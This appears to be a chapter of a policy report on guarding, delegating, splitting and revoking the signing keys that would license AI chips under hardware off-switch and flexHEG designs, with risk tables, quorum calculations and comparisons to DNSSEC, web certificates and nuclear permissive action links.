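Software companies also have to guard signing keys, though few could hold a ceremony for every release. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and software makers, sets rules for the certificates that let an operating system identify who signed a program. Since June 2023, a company with one of these certificates has had to create and keep its private key in a certified hardware module, either its own or one run by a cloud or signing service. Before that, a company with an ordinary certificate could promise to keep the key on an uncertified USB token.

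Certificate issuers must now check that the company complies. For example, they can ask for a statement signed by the module that the key cannot leave it, or for an auditor's report. Issuers may use their own root keys to approve working keys and for some administrative signing, but not to sign customers' programs. Backing up or restoring an issuer's key requires at least two trusted people acting together.

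The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) also cut the maximum life of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting in March 2026. No member voted against it. Shorter lives reduce how long a thief can use a stolen key, but only if devices check the certificate's expiry date. Windows did not do this for Nvidia's stolen certificates.

None of this would cover the firmware-signing key for an AI chip. The manufacturer puts its own public key in the chip, so it needs no certificate and doesn't have to follow the Forum's rules. MSI's leaked Boot Guard keys were of this kind. A licensing scheme would therefore have to impose a similar hardware rule on chip manufacturers. Even then, an intruder who controlled the server that submits new firmware for signing could get malicious firmware signed.

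### How many signatures a second

Ceremonies work for the DNS because its root key signs so little. In Petrie's example, a million chips with a thousand security blocks each, renewed twice a day, need 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Issuing one license per chip per month would require only about 0.4 signatures a second. For comparison, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that provides free website certificates, first issued more than ten million in a day in September 2025, according to its *10 years*.

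| Arrangement | Signatures a day | Average per second |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch, two licenses per block per day | 2 billion | 23,000 |
| Let's Encrypt's first ten-million day (certificates) | 10 million | 116 |
| Embedded off-switch, one signature per chip twice a day | 2 million | 23 |
| Firmware design, 10^15 cycles per license at two billion cycles a second | 173,000 | 2 |
| One license per chip per month | 33,000 | 0.4 |

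The embedded design needs a key that signs automatically around the clock, on machines that accept requests from outside. Nobody could approve 23,000 requests a second by hand, and the issuer couldn't save them up for a quarterly ceremony because each block needs an answer to a fresh nonce twice a day. If one HSM could make 2,000 signatures a second, the issuer would need 12 of them for the normal load, and 139 to restart the whole fleet within an hour. If they all used the same key, each HSM would hold another copy to protect.

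The issuer could cut the load by signing once per chip. The chip would hash its thousand nonces and combine the hashes in pairs until one remained, forming a Merkle tree, and the issuer would sign only that last hash. Each block would then check the signature and recompute the roughly ten hashes that link its own nonce to the signed one. This would reduce the load to 23 signatures a second, but every block would need a hashing circuit, which Petrie's design doesn't include. Signing would still have to be automatic, because a chip that had just restarted couldn't wait for a ceremony.

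With monthly licenses in the firmware design, the issuer might not need an online key. It knows each chip's ID and can number licenses in advance, so it could sign the next three months' licenses at a quarterly ceremony. That is three million signatures, which would take 50 minutes at 1,000 a second. An ordinary server could release the licenses month by month, and the issuer could still stop a chip by withholding its next license.

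A thief who broke into that server would find at most three months of licenses, each usable on only one chip. But the people at the ceremony couldn't read three million entries, so they would have to trust software to compare the list with the approved chips. The issuer would also need a separate way to license chips sold between ceremonies.

### Delegated keys on a small chip

An issuer that has to sign automatically can still keep a root key offline and use a separate issuing key for daily work. The root key would sign a short certificate containing the issuing key's public half and limits on how that key may be used. The issuer would send this certificate with each license. The chip would check the certificate against the root public key it already holds, then check the license against the issuing key in the certificate.

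This should fit into one of Petrie's security blocks. The block already has a circuit for checking ECDSA signatures and could use it twice. The main addition would be memory for the second public key. On a 256-bit curve, that key takes up to 512 bits, or about 3,000 transistors in ordinary memory cells, compared with the 40,000 that Petrie allows for a whole block. The certificate would need a short, fixed format, because a circuit that could interpret the many optional fields in the certificates web browsers read would be much larger and more likely to contain mistakes.

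Enforcing the limits is harder. Verisign's approvals expire, but a security block has no clock, so it can't determine a certificate's age. Petrie's main block also can't keep a record of the newest certificate it has received through a restart. A stolen issuing key would therefore keep working on these blocks for the life of the chip. The certificate could at least restrict the key to one batch of chips.

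A chip that numbers its licenses can limit which licenses an issuing key may sign, even without a clock. In the firmware design, a certificate could allow an issuing key to sign only licenses 41 to 50, each for no more than 10^15 cycles. A thief with that key could run any one chip for at most 58 days at two billion cycles a second. The thief also couldn't lock the chip out permanently by signing a license with an enormous ID. Petrie's alternative block, which builds its nonces from a license counter, could apply the same limit.

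Delegation also adds a step where mistakes can halt the whole system. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for nearly two and a half hours because the certificates linking its new root keys to its old ones lacked a required field (Taylor, 2026, *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next*). If a license issuer had the same problem, chips with one-day licenses renewed halfway through their term would keep running unless they restarted.

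### Backups and deletion

Petrie recommends several encrypted backups of the license-signing key in different places, but each backup gives thieves another copy to look for. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy and a 0.1 percent chance of a theft, and that the sites' risks are independent.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them in a year | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
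|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.4% |

The second copy makes loss a hundred times less likely and theft twice as likely. Further copies protect against loss less than the table suggests, because failures at real sites are not independent. An administrator with access to every site could erase all the copies, and so could a software fault shared by all the HSMs. Each new site still adds to the risk of theft.

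Encryption makes a stolen backup less useful. IANA keeps two encrypted backups of the root key at each site, in sealed bags. It has divided the key that decrypts them among seven outsiders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. But if three or more shares were lost, the backups would be unreadable.

If IANA loses track of a backup while distributing a new root key, it must treat that key as compromised and never put it into use. A license issuer could follow the same rule only before its public key was built into chips.

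Both of IANA's sites are in the United States. If a group of states ran the license issuer, keeping every backup in one country would let that country's government seize or destroy them all. An HSM that erases its keys when someone tampers with it protects against theft, but a saboteur can destroy that copy of the key by attacking the case.

Issuers also need to destroy keys they no longer use, like the old one stolen from Microsoft. IANA's policy forbids archiving old root keys. A key expires thirty days after it is replaced and retired, and staff must destroy it at each site's next ceremony. IANA also destroys old equipment. It scheduled two HSMs for destruction at the August ceremony in California and two more in April in Virginia, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026).

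Deleting a key doesn't always destroy it. The CA/Browser Forum's rules cover the keys that certificate issuers use to record when someone signed a program. In most cases, the issuer must remove such a key from its HSM within 18 months, in front of at least two trusted staff, but may keep the key in existing backups. Only a separate "key destruction ceremony" eliminates every copy. A state that wanted to be sure an old license-signing key was gone would need to ask whether the key had been destroyed in such a ceremony or only removed from the HSM.

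Retiring a license-signing key would take much longer. If each batch of chips with embedded off-switches had its own key, the issuer would have to guard each key until the last chip in its batch was out of use, because deleting the key earlier would lock out the chips still in use.

### Public logs of licenses

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that helps people detect false website certificates. Issuers record the certificates they sign, and a website's owner can search the logs for any they didn't request. Sigsum, an open-source project, applies the same idea to other signing keys. Its logs use a Merkle tree, so the operator can't change or remove an old entry without detection. In FOSDEM's *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a developer explained that each signature comes with a proof that it is in the log, which the recipient can check offline.

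If chips accepted only logged licenses, a thief with the license-signing key could no longer forge licenses secretly, because the issuer could compare the log with its own records and find any it had never approved. Möller, who works on Sigsum, says Sigsum aims to detect and perhaps deter attacks that use a stolen key, but doesn't prevent them. Detection would be especially valuable for an agreement between states, because a key thief in that setting depends on secrecy.

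A log could also expose licenses that a government had forced the issuer to sign, since they would appear with all the others. But other states could recognize these licenses as a violation only if they knew which chips belonged to which project.

Checking the proof would be a lot of work for a small security block. At two billion licenses a day, the log would have about 730 billion entries after a year, and each proof would need about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. The block would also have to check signatures from the log's operator and from the independent witnesses who confirm that everyone sees the same log. If these signatures used the same algorithm as the license, someone who had broken that algorithm could forge the proof too.

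In June 2026 Sigsum released sign-if-logged, a tool that moves the log check from the verifier to the signing device. A USB security key called a TKey signs data only if the log already contains it, so the verifier checks only an ordinary signature. With a similar device, an intruder on the issuer's servers couldn't sign a license without leaving a public record, although someone who extracted the key could. However, Sigsum ties each signing key to one device, so the issuer couldn't make an ordinary backup of the key. It would need several devices, each with its own key, and chips that accepted any of those keys.

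Logging firmware would be easier than logging licenses, because a manufacturer releases far fewer firmware versions than licenses. The manufacturer could promise to list every version on its website, and anyone could then spot a log entry missing from the list. This would make it harder to secretly give one customer a malicious version.

A log would reveal much less about lockout, because it records signatures and not refusals. If the issuer cut a company off, new entries for its chips would stop, just as they would if the chips had burned out. Owners would have to log their requests too, so that anyone could see which ones had gone unanswered. If someone broke a chip's lock and ran it without a license, the log wouldn't show that either.

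Companies might also object to the log because, if its entries included chip IDs, competitors could estimate how many chips a company was running and how fast it was expanding. Publishing only hashes would hide this, but outsiders would then have to ask the issuer or the owner what each entry meant. And if chips required proof of logging before accepting a license, a long failure of the log or its witnesses would stop the chips too.

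## Splitting signing authority among several parties

If one party holds the license-signing key, anyone who hacks, bribes or commands that party can forge or withhold licenses. An issuer can reduce this dependence with a quorum, or k-of-n rule, under which a chip accepts a license only if at least k of n named holders have approved it. The holders could be regulators, companies or states. FlexHEG would use a similar rule for firmware updates. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each license as a defense against a leaked key.

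### Separate signatures, threshold signatures and shared keys

In the simplest quorum, each holder signs separately with its own private key, and the chip stores all n public keys. Petrie and Aarne's program for checking firmware updates counts each signer only once, so that one holder can't sign three times and be counted as three.

Separate signatures show which parties approved each license, but the chip has to store more keys and check more signatures. Five public keys on a 256-bit curve take up 2,560 bits. Hard-wiring them into one of Petrie's security blocks would add a few thousand transistors to the block's 40,000, and a 3-of-5 rule would require the block to run its signature check three times per license.

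A threshold signature moves this work from the chip to the holders. The chip stores one public key and checks one ordinary signature, so Petrie's block would need no changes. Each holder has a share of the private key, and any k of them can jointly compute the signature without ever assembling the key. The key need not exist in one place even at the start, because it can be generated as shares across several independent secure devices, as *provable hardware wallets* describes. The holders can also replace their shares without changing the public key, which would suit a chip whose public key is fixed. But if k former holders had kept their old shares, they could still sign.

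The joint calculation is complicated for ECDSA, and researchers have found exploitable flaws in software that performs it. The holders also have to exchange messages for each signature, which is a burden at the 23,000 signatures a second that the embedded off-switch might need. The finished signature doesn't show who took part, so a state that helped sign a forbidden license could deny it.

An issuer could instead divide an ordinary private key into shares and reassemble it whenever it has to sign. The usual method encodes the key in a curve. For a 2-of-n rule, the curve is a straight line, the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Larger quorums use curves that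 take more points to determine.

IANA protects its backups in a similar way, but the method is poorly suited to daily signing. The complete key sits on one machine whenever the holders sign, and an intruder who copies it there can then sign without them. IANA has a separate rule that three of seven officers must bring smartcards to its ceremonies. This rule controls access to an HSM that holds the whole key, so someone who broke into the HSM could ignore the rule.

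None of these methods helps much if one company's firmware-signing key can still override the license check, as it can in Petrie's firmware design. Signing firmware would have to require a quorum as well.

### Why protection against forgery weakens protection against lockout

To forge a license, an attacker has to compromise k holders. A lockout happens when so many holders refuse or fail that fewer than k are left. If *x* of them refuse, *n* − *x* remain, so chips stop when *n* − *x* is less than *k*. The smallest number of refusals that causes a lockout is therefore

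*x* = *n* − *k* + 1

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With a fixed set of holders, each extra signature that the chip requires makes forgery harder by one holder and lockout easier by one. (Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block a decision at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two refusals still leave three willing signers.)

Suppose that there are five independent holders. Over some period, each has a 5 percent chance of being compromised and a 10 percent chance of refusing or being unable to sign. These figures are only for illustration. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that an attacker has at least three holders is

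10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five holders are compromised. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders from the five. The same calculation with 10 percent in place of 5 percent gives the chance that at least three holders refuse.

| Signatures required | Chance of forgery | Refusals that cause a lockout | Chance of lockout |
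|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 41% |

With a single key holder, the chance of forgery would be 5 percent and the chance of lockout 10 percent. The 3-of-5 rule makes both far less likely. Requiring only one of five signatures makes forgery more than four times as likely as with a single holder, because the attacker can pick the worst-guarded key. If all five signatures are required, lockout is four times as likely as with a single holder.

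The best number of required signatures depends on how the harm from a forgery compares with the harm from a lockout. On these figures, moving from three signatures to two adds 2.14 percentage points of forgery risk and removes 0.81 points of lockout risk, so it is worthwhile only if a lockout would do at least 2.6 times as much harm as a forgery. Moving from three to four is worthwhile only if a forgery would do at least 65 times as much harm as a lockout. Three of five is therefore the best rule across a wide range of views about how the two harms compare.

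Adding key holders can reduce both risks at once. With the same individual chances, a 4-of-7 rule lowers the chance of forgery to 0.02 percent and the chance of lockout to 0.27 percent. But it requires two more organizations that can guard a key well, and the improvement may disappear if the new holders are careless.

Cryptographers themselves have misjudged how many key holders to require. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, their academic society, had to void its own election because one of three trustees lost his key. Decrypting the result required all three trustees' keys, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. This prevented any two from colluding to read the votes. heise online's *WTF* observed that collusion had seemed to the group a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The society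 will now require only two of the three keys, NDTV reported. If each trustee had an independent 10 percent chance of losing a key, that change would cut the chance of lockout from 27 percent to 2.8 percent.

The society could vote again, but if the holders of a license-signing key lost too many of its shares, chips with a fixed public key would never run again.

Some designers want the chips to be easy to stop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests in *d/acc* (2025) that industrial AI chips should run only if they get weekly signatures from each of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. He wants a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI becomes acutely dangerous. Because every signature is required, one worried signer could stop the chips in an emergency, but one lost key or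 hostile government could also stop them at any other time.

The signatures in Buterin's scheme wouldn't name a device, so the same three signatures would keep every chip in the world running. Signing volume would not be a problem, since the three bodies could meet for a short ceremony each week. They also couldn't cut off one company or country without cutting off everyone. But a smuggled chip would run as well as any other, so the scheme couldn't enforce export controls.

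### Holders who fail together

The figures in the table are valid only if the holders fail independently. But real holders may buy the same equipment, depend on the same network or belong to the same alliance. Suppose all five use the same model of HSM, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw that opens all of them. The chance of forgery then rises from 0.12 percent to 1.1 percent under the 3-of-5 rule, and about 32,000-fold, to 1 percent, under the 5-of-5 rule. Requiring more signatures can't bring the chance below 1 percent, but buying different HSMs could.

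Alliances have a larger effect. Suppose that three of the five holders are allies who always act together, with a 5 percent chance that an attacker controls the alliance and a 10 percent chance that the alliance refuses to sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the alliance can sign alone, and the other two holders are too few to sign without it. The chances of forgery and lockout are then 5 percent and 10 percent, the same as if one party held the only key. Requiring a fourth signature lowers the chance of forgery to 0.5 percent, because the attacker also needs a holder outside the alliance, and raises the chance of lockout only to 10.9 percent.

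Aarne and Petrie consider giving states different numbers of votes, which a state could divide among several independent representatives. They expect governments to make their representatives vote together anyway, in which case dividing the votes wouldn't help. A rule could instead require at least one signature from each rival bloc, so that allies couldn't forge a license among themselves, but either bloc could then stop every chip by refusing to sign.

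Holders can also lose their independence by relying on the same information. Each holder's server has to sign automatically because it handles thousands of licenses a second. If all five servers get their list of approved chips from one regulator's database, an intruder who edits that database gets five genuine signatures without stealing a key. Each holder therefore needs its own record of which chips to approve. Separate records cost more and lead to honest disagreements. If two holders record a sale a day late, for example, the newly sold chips get only three signatures in the meantime, one fewer than a 4-of-5 rule requires.

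### A license from any one major state

To protect against lockout through abuse of power, Aarne and Petrie suggest a very low threshold, where a license from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip. If a government quarreled with a foreign company and refused it a license, the company could apply to another state on the list. Its chips would stop only if every listed state refused, which has a 0.001 percent chance in the five-holder example.

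The weakness is that each state can also license itself. If several states agree to cap AI training and only licenses enforce the cap, a state that wants to break the agreement can sign licenses for its own forbidden training run with its genuine key, and its chips will accept them. Petrie and colleagues warn of the same problem with lists of computations that are always allowed, since states that could add to such a list on their own might undermine international rules. A smuggler would also need only one friendly government to sign licenses for smuggled chips.

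Requiring signatures from any two of five key holders helps a little. A state that holds one of the signing keys and wants to cheat needs only one accomplice, which might be an ally. If the rule requires *k* signatures, a cheating state needs *k* − 1 accomplices, whereas an outside thief has to compromise *k* holders.

Other states might ask for proof that no such license exists. A state can easily prove it signed something by showing the signature. Petrie and Aarne think that a state trying to prove it did not sign would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key. It would also have to convince the others that it had no undeclared copy of the key.

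One-state licensing would still stop stolen chips and criminal groups that no listed state supports. It makes more sense with flexHEG than with Petrie's off-switch, because a flexHEG chip's guarantee processor can enforce a training cap whether or not the chip has a license. One state's signature would then switch the chip on without lifting the cap. Petrie's off-switch only counts operations, so a one-state license would permit any training run on chips that use it.

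### One signature for ordinary use, several for large runs

An issuer could also require different numbers of signatures for different kinds of work. One state's license would cover everyday computing, while a training run above an agreed scale would need approval from several states. Petrie and colleagues suggest, as separate ideas, that chips might need a license only above some amount of computation and that particular training runs might need signatures from one or more authorities.

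With the five holders described earlier, ordinary use would require one signature and a large run would require four. A lockout would have a 0.001 percent chance of stopping everyday work, so a hospital could keep analyzing scans while governments argued about a new model. An attacker would have a 0.003 percent chance of forging approval for a large run. The chance of forging an ordinary license would still be 22.6 percent, but a forged one would permit only work below the threshold.

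The chip has to determine how large a run is, which is difficult when thousands of chips share the work. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a log of every chip that has contributed to its data and how many operations each has done, and send this log along with any results. The receiving processor adds new chips to its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher of the two operation counts.

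Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. A's log then lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in all. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and wrongly report 5,000. For a million chips, the full log would take about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data AI chips normally exchange.

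An owner could try to restart the count by saving a half-trained model outside the system and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore delay loading large amounts of outside data, or require an auditor to vouch for the data. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27.

Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could train several smaller models and combine them into one system, and no chip would be able to detect the whole. They expect the combined system to perform somewhat worse, so a lower threshold for single training runs might compensate. A state could also use ordinary licenses to run a vast number of copies of an existing model. If the danger comes from such use rather than from training, a threshold for single runs would not detect it.

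Aarne and Petrie mention a simpler division between chips for AI research and chips for running finished models. States could keep a veto over the research chips and set fixed rules on the others to prevent their use for research. Chips would then not have to measure the size of a run to determine how many signatures are required, but the fixed rules would need a way to detect research.

Requiring several signatures also lets rivals obstruct one another. Under the 4-of-5 rule, a state that applies for a large run signs for itself and needs three of the other four parties to agree. It gets approval 95 percent of the time if each of the four has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, but only 31 percent of the time if each has a 50 percent chance. A state that expected its rivals to obstruct it would have good reason to stay out of the scheme or keep older chips in reserve.

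The signers would need to know enough about a run to judge it, but its details may be valuable secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that developers might use zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control over training runs. His open questions include who chooses the signers, how they manage their keys and what should happen when one of them doesn't answer. The last question matters most for lockout. A failed server can block a run if silence counts as refusal, but if silence counts as consent, an attacker can win a vote by disabling the servers of those who would object.

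### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sastry and colleagues compare multiparty control of AI training to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They say several authorized people are needed to unlock a weapon, which reduces the risk that one person will set it off by mistake or out of malice. The precedent shows that governments will accept a technical barrier to their own use of a powerful technology when they fear misuse enough.

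But the people who unlock a nuclear weapon all serve one government. A superior can replace an officer who refuses a lawful order, but nobody can replace a state that refuses to sign a license. No nuclear power needs its rival's permission to unlock its own weapons. Accepting a quorum of rival states would therefore be a much larger concession than accepting a permissive action link.

A weapon also stays locked its whole life, and nothing is lost in peacetime if nobody unlocks it. Armed forces do worry that a lock might fail in war, but a licensed chip needs permission every week or even every day, and its owner loses money whenever permission is late. The military that wants the weapon locked also guards it, whereas a licensed AI chip sits in the building of an owner who may want to defeat its lock.

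The comparison works better for a single very large training run, which is rare and can usually wait a few days for signatures. Even there, Sastry and colleagues warn that while shared control can make it harder for one actor to do something reckless, it also gives enormous power to every party with a veto, and that vetoes have often blocked progress most people wanted.

### How flexHEG would change its rules

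A threshold for large runs will need adjusting as AI develops, so the states must also agree on who can change it. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie set out for flexHEG, a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers, and the factory loads their public keys into each guarantee processor.

- Every approver must sign any new set of rules.
- Each set of rules has a limited lifetime, for example three months, after which the device locks down unless it has received an update or an extension.
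- A smaller fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current rules.

Requiring unanimous approval prevents a majority from changing the rules to harm one member. If three of four approvers could change the rules, they might slow down a type of chip that only the fourth uses, perhaps to force the fourth to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

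A veto also has drawbacks. The approver least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules can be, and agreement takes longer with every approver added. If a state finds a security hole that lets it break the rules on its own chips, it can refuse to sign the update that would fix the hole and remain the only state able to break them.

Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different updates, with a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within a set range. A lower threshold for security fixes would be risky, because a fix usually changes code and the device can't determine whether new code only repairs a fault or also changes the rules. Approvers who could pass a fix without the others could also pass a rule change disguised as a fix.

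Changes to the list of signers need at least as much protection as changes to the rules. Suppose all five signers must approve a new rule, but any three can change the list. Three signers could then remove the other two and unanimously pass any rule they like.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would then update when they wanted to, without expiring rules to force them, so a deadlock among the approvers couldn't stop any chips. This would work well if rules started strict and were relaxed as people learned which uses were safe. But the approvers couldn't respond to a new danger with a stricter rule, or make owners install a security fix.

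### Secret extensions of old rules

The power to extend old rules prevents one approver from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign new rules, but it also creates an opportunity to cheat. Suppose that an extension needs only one signature, and that all the approvers sign stricter rules after discovering a new danger. One state then secretly signs an extension of the old rules and loads it in some of its own data centers. The chips there accept the extension because it is valid and they cannot detect that newer rules exist. That state can keep using them under the old rules while everyone else follows the new ones.

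Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies, each with a weakness. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension. With three approvers and a majority rule, an approver who wants to grant a secret extension needs one accomplice. But two approvers can now block every extension and make demands of the third, whereas blocking takes all three if one signature is enough. With *n* approvers, the number needed to grant an extension and the number needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1, so each additional signature required reduces by one the number of approvers needed to cause a lockout.

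Chips could also report which firmware they are running, and rollback protection would stop them from returning to the old version after installing the new one. But a state could hide chips that don't report by claiming it had lost them in transit and running them in a secret data center. The other states would have to decide whether to believe the claim.

The third remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor. That device would number and record everything it signs, and would not sign an extension that conflicts with an update it has already approved. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. Backups would be one difficulty, because a second device with the same key and a separate record could sign the conflicting extension.

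Another option, suggested by Buterin, is for chips to require proof that the signatures they receive have appeared on a public blockchain. If flexHEG devices required the same proof for every extension, the other approvers would soon see any extension that broke an agreement. The drawback, as with a public log of licenses, is that chips would stop if the publication system failed for long.

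## Revoking and replacing a compromised key

Someone may steal a signing key even if the issuer guards and divides its keys carefully. The issuer then has to make chips reject licenses signed with the stolen key and accept licenses signed with a new key, so that honest owners can keep working. Revocation, which means telling devices to stop trusting a key before it expires, only makes chips reject the old licenses.

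### How the web revokes certificates

Most experience with revocation comes from websites. A website identifies itself with a certificate, in which an issuer confirms the site's public key. Someone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, so browsers need a way to learn before then that the certificate should no longer be trusted.

One way to check whether a certificate has been revoked is to use a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of the certificates that an issuer has withdrawn. The browser looks up each certificate in its latest copy of the list, which may be out of date.

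An online status check is more current. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser checks the site's certificate with the issuer's server while connecting. But if the server didn't answer, browsers usually connected anyway, a policy called soft-fail. An attacker who can send a victim to a fake site can often block the status check too, so soft-fail gives little protection against this attack. A stricter option, Must-Staple, let a site's owner tell browsers to refuse the connection unless the site supplied a recent signed status. Helme writes in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that few owners wanted it because their sites would then depend on a server they didn't control.

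Let's Encrypt switched off its online status checks on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, since each check shows the issuer which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025) postponed the end of Google's checks until 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time. Without these checks, investigators lose the kind of record they used to count DigiNotar's victims.

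The remaining method is to issue certificates that expire so soon that revocation hardly matters. Let's Encrypt has offered certificates that last 160 hours since January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and says many users stay exposed until a certificate expires, which can take 90 days. The short certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will cut its maximum certificate lifetime to 45 days by February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029.

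Shorter certificate lifetimes make websites more dependent on the issuer. According to mySites.guru's *Let's Encrypt issuance halted* (2026), renewal programs commonly replace a 90-day certificate after 60 days. That leaves a month to fix the problem if renewal fails, compared with 80 hours for a 160-hour certificate renewed halfway through its lifetime.

A chip license is also short-lived, but someone who has stolen the license-signing key can sign a new license whenever the old one expires. The chip equivalent of a short-lived certificate would be for the chip to stop trusting the license-signing key after a set period unless a different key renews that trust.

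### Why revocation may never reach smuggled chips

A browser's user wants to know when a key has been stolen, but someone running smuggled chips on forged licenses wants to keep that information from reaching the chips and controls every cable that could carry it. The operator can therefore block a revocation message in the same way as an "off" command.

Revoking a stolen license-signing key mainly affects chips whose owners were already following the rules. Honest owners would install the revocation promptly, but most of them were never using forged licenses. They would still gain some protection against sabotage, such as a malicious license that uses up a chip's counter.

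Revocation is much more useful after the theft of a firmware-signing key. The thief could use that key to disable other people's chips, so the owners of those chips would benefit from rejecting it quickly, just as browser users benefit from rejecting a compromised key.

Under an agreement between states, inspectors could ask each declared data center for attestations that its chips no longer accept the old key, and a state that refused would attract suspicion. The old key could then be revoked on declared chips even if their owner would rather avoid it, but not on chips in a secret data center.

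To stop hidden chips, designers have to make them reject a license-signing key when they receive no confirmation that it is still good. A chip could require regular confirmation, signed with a different key. After a theft, the issuer would stop sending it, and the chip would stop working no matter what its owner blocked. This scheme is much like the strict status check that website owners rejected, and it has the same weakness, because a failure of the confirmation service would also stop honest owners' chips.

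The proof also has to be fresh. Petrie's main security block has no clock, so it could check freshness only if the proof included the block's current nonce. In practice, every license would then need a second signature.

### Five ways to prepare a chip for a stolen key

The designs differ in what they do for honest owners after someone steals a license-signing key, and in whether they stop anyone from using forged licenses.

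| Preparation | Honest owners' chips after the theft | Smuggled chips with forged licenses | How it could cause a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public key fixed in the circuit | Keep running if the issuer keeps using the stolen key | Run for the life of the chip | Loss of the private key bricks every chip |
| Spare key slots | Move to the next key | Keep running, unless the old slot closes automatically | An attacker closes the slots that the issuer needs |
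| A separate key for each batch | Are affected only in one batch | Run only if they belong to that batch | Loss of a key bricks one batch |
| Firmware that expires | Get a new key with the next version | Stop when their version expires | The next version arrives late or not at all |
| Several signature schemes, each with its own key | Keep running | Stop, unless the thief has every key | Loss of any one key stops the chip |

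If the public key can't be changed, the issuer has no good response to a theft. If it stops signing licenses, honest owners' chips stop working while the thief's keep running on forged ones. It would probably have to keep using a key it knows someone else has. Boot Guard computers already have this problem, and their keys are still leaking. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a case from March 2025 in which the computer maker Clevo left Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package.

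The factory could store several public keys in each chip, each in its own slot, so that the issuer could move to a spare key. The issuer would keep the matching private keys in separate places. The chip would retire a key by blowing a fuse that closes its slot. Something similar may already exist for firmware, since the H100 product brief that Petrie quotes lists key revocation among the chip's secure-boot features.

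The difficulty is deciding which keys may close which slots. If any key could close any other key's slot, someone who stole key 1 could close all the others, and the issuer's only working key would be one the thief also had. A safer rule would let each key close only lower-numbered slots, so a thief with key 1 couldn't close any. But a thief with the last key could close all the others, so that key needs the best protection, even though the issuer expects to leave it unused for years.

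Slots could also close after a set number of licenses, which would work on smuggled chips because the chip needs no message. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip might accept key 1 only for licenses 1 to 20 and key 2 only for the next 20. At 10^15 cycles per license and two billion cycles a second, someone who stole key 1 could run a new chip for at most 116 days. But every chip would then have to change keys on schedule even if no key had been stolen, and if a key were lost, each chip would stop when it reached the licenses that required that key.

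Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the effect of a theft. Suppose an issuer divides a million chips into 100 batches, and each key has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of being stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 0.1 percent with a single key to 9.5 percent, but each theft exposes only 10,000 chips instead of a million. The average number exposed per year stays the same. Batch keys make it less likely that all the chips are exposed at once, unless all 100 keys are stored in one HSM, where an intruder who can use the HSM can use every key.

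It also matters who gets which batch. If a smuggler's whole shipment came from one batch, a single stolen key would unlock all of it. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random mix of devices to defend against sabotaged production, and this would also limit the damage from a stolen key. A cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about 100 from any one batch, so the owner would lose only 1 percent of the cluster if that batch's key were compromised.

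AMD used the same key for its processors from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4, instead of a separate key for each generation. The key was an example from a published NIST document. Matrosov and Pagani recount that Google researchers found a way to forge valid updates to the microcode that controls how AMD's processors carry out instructions.

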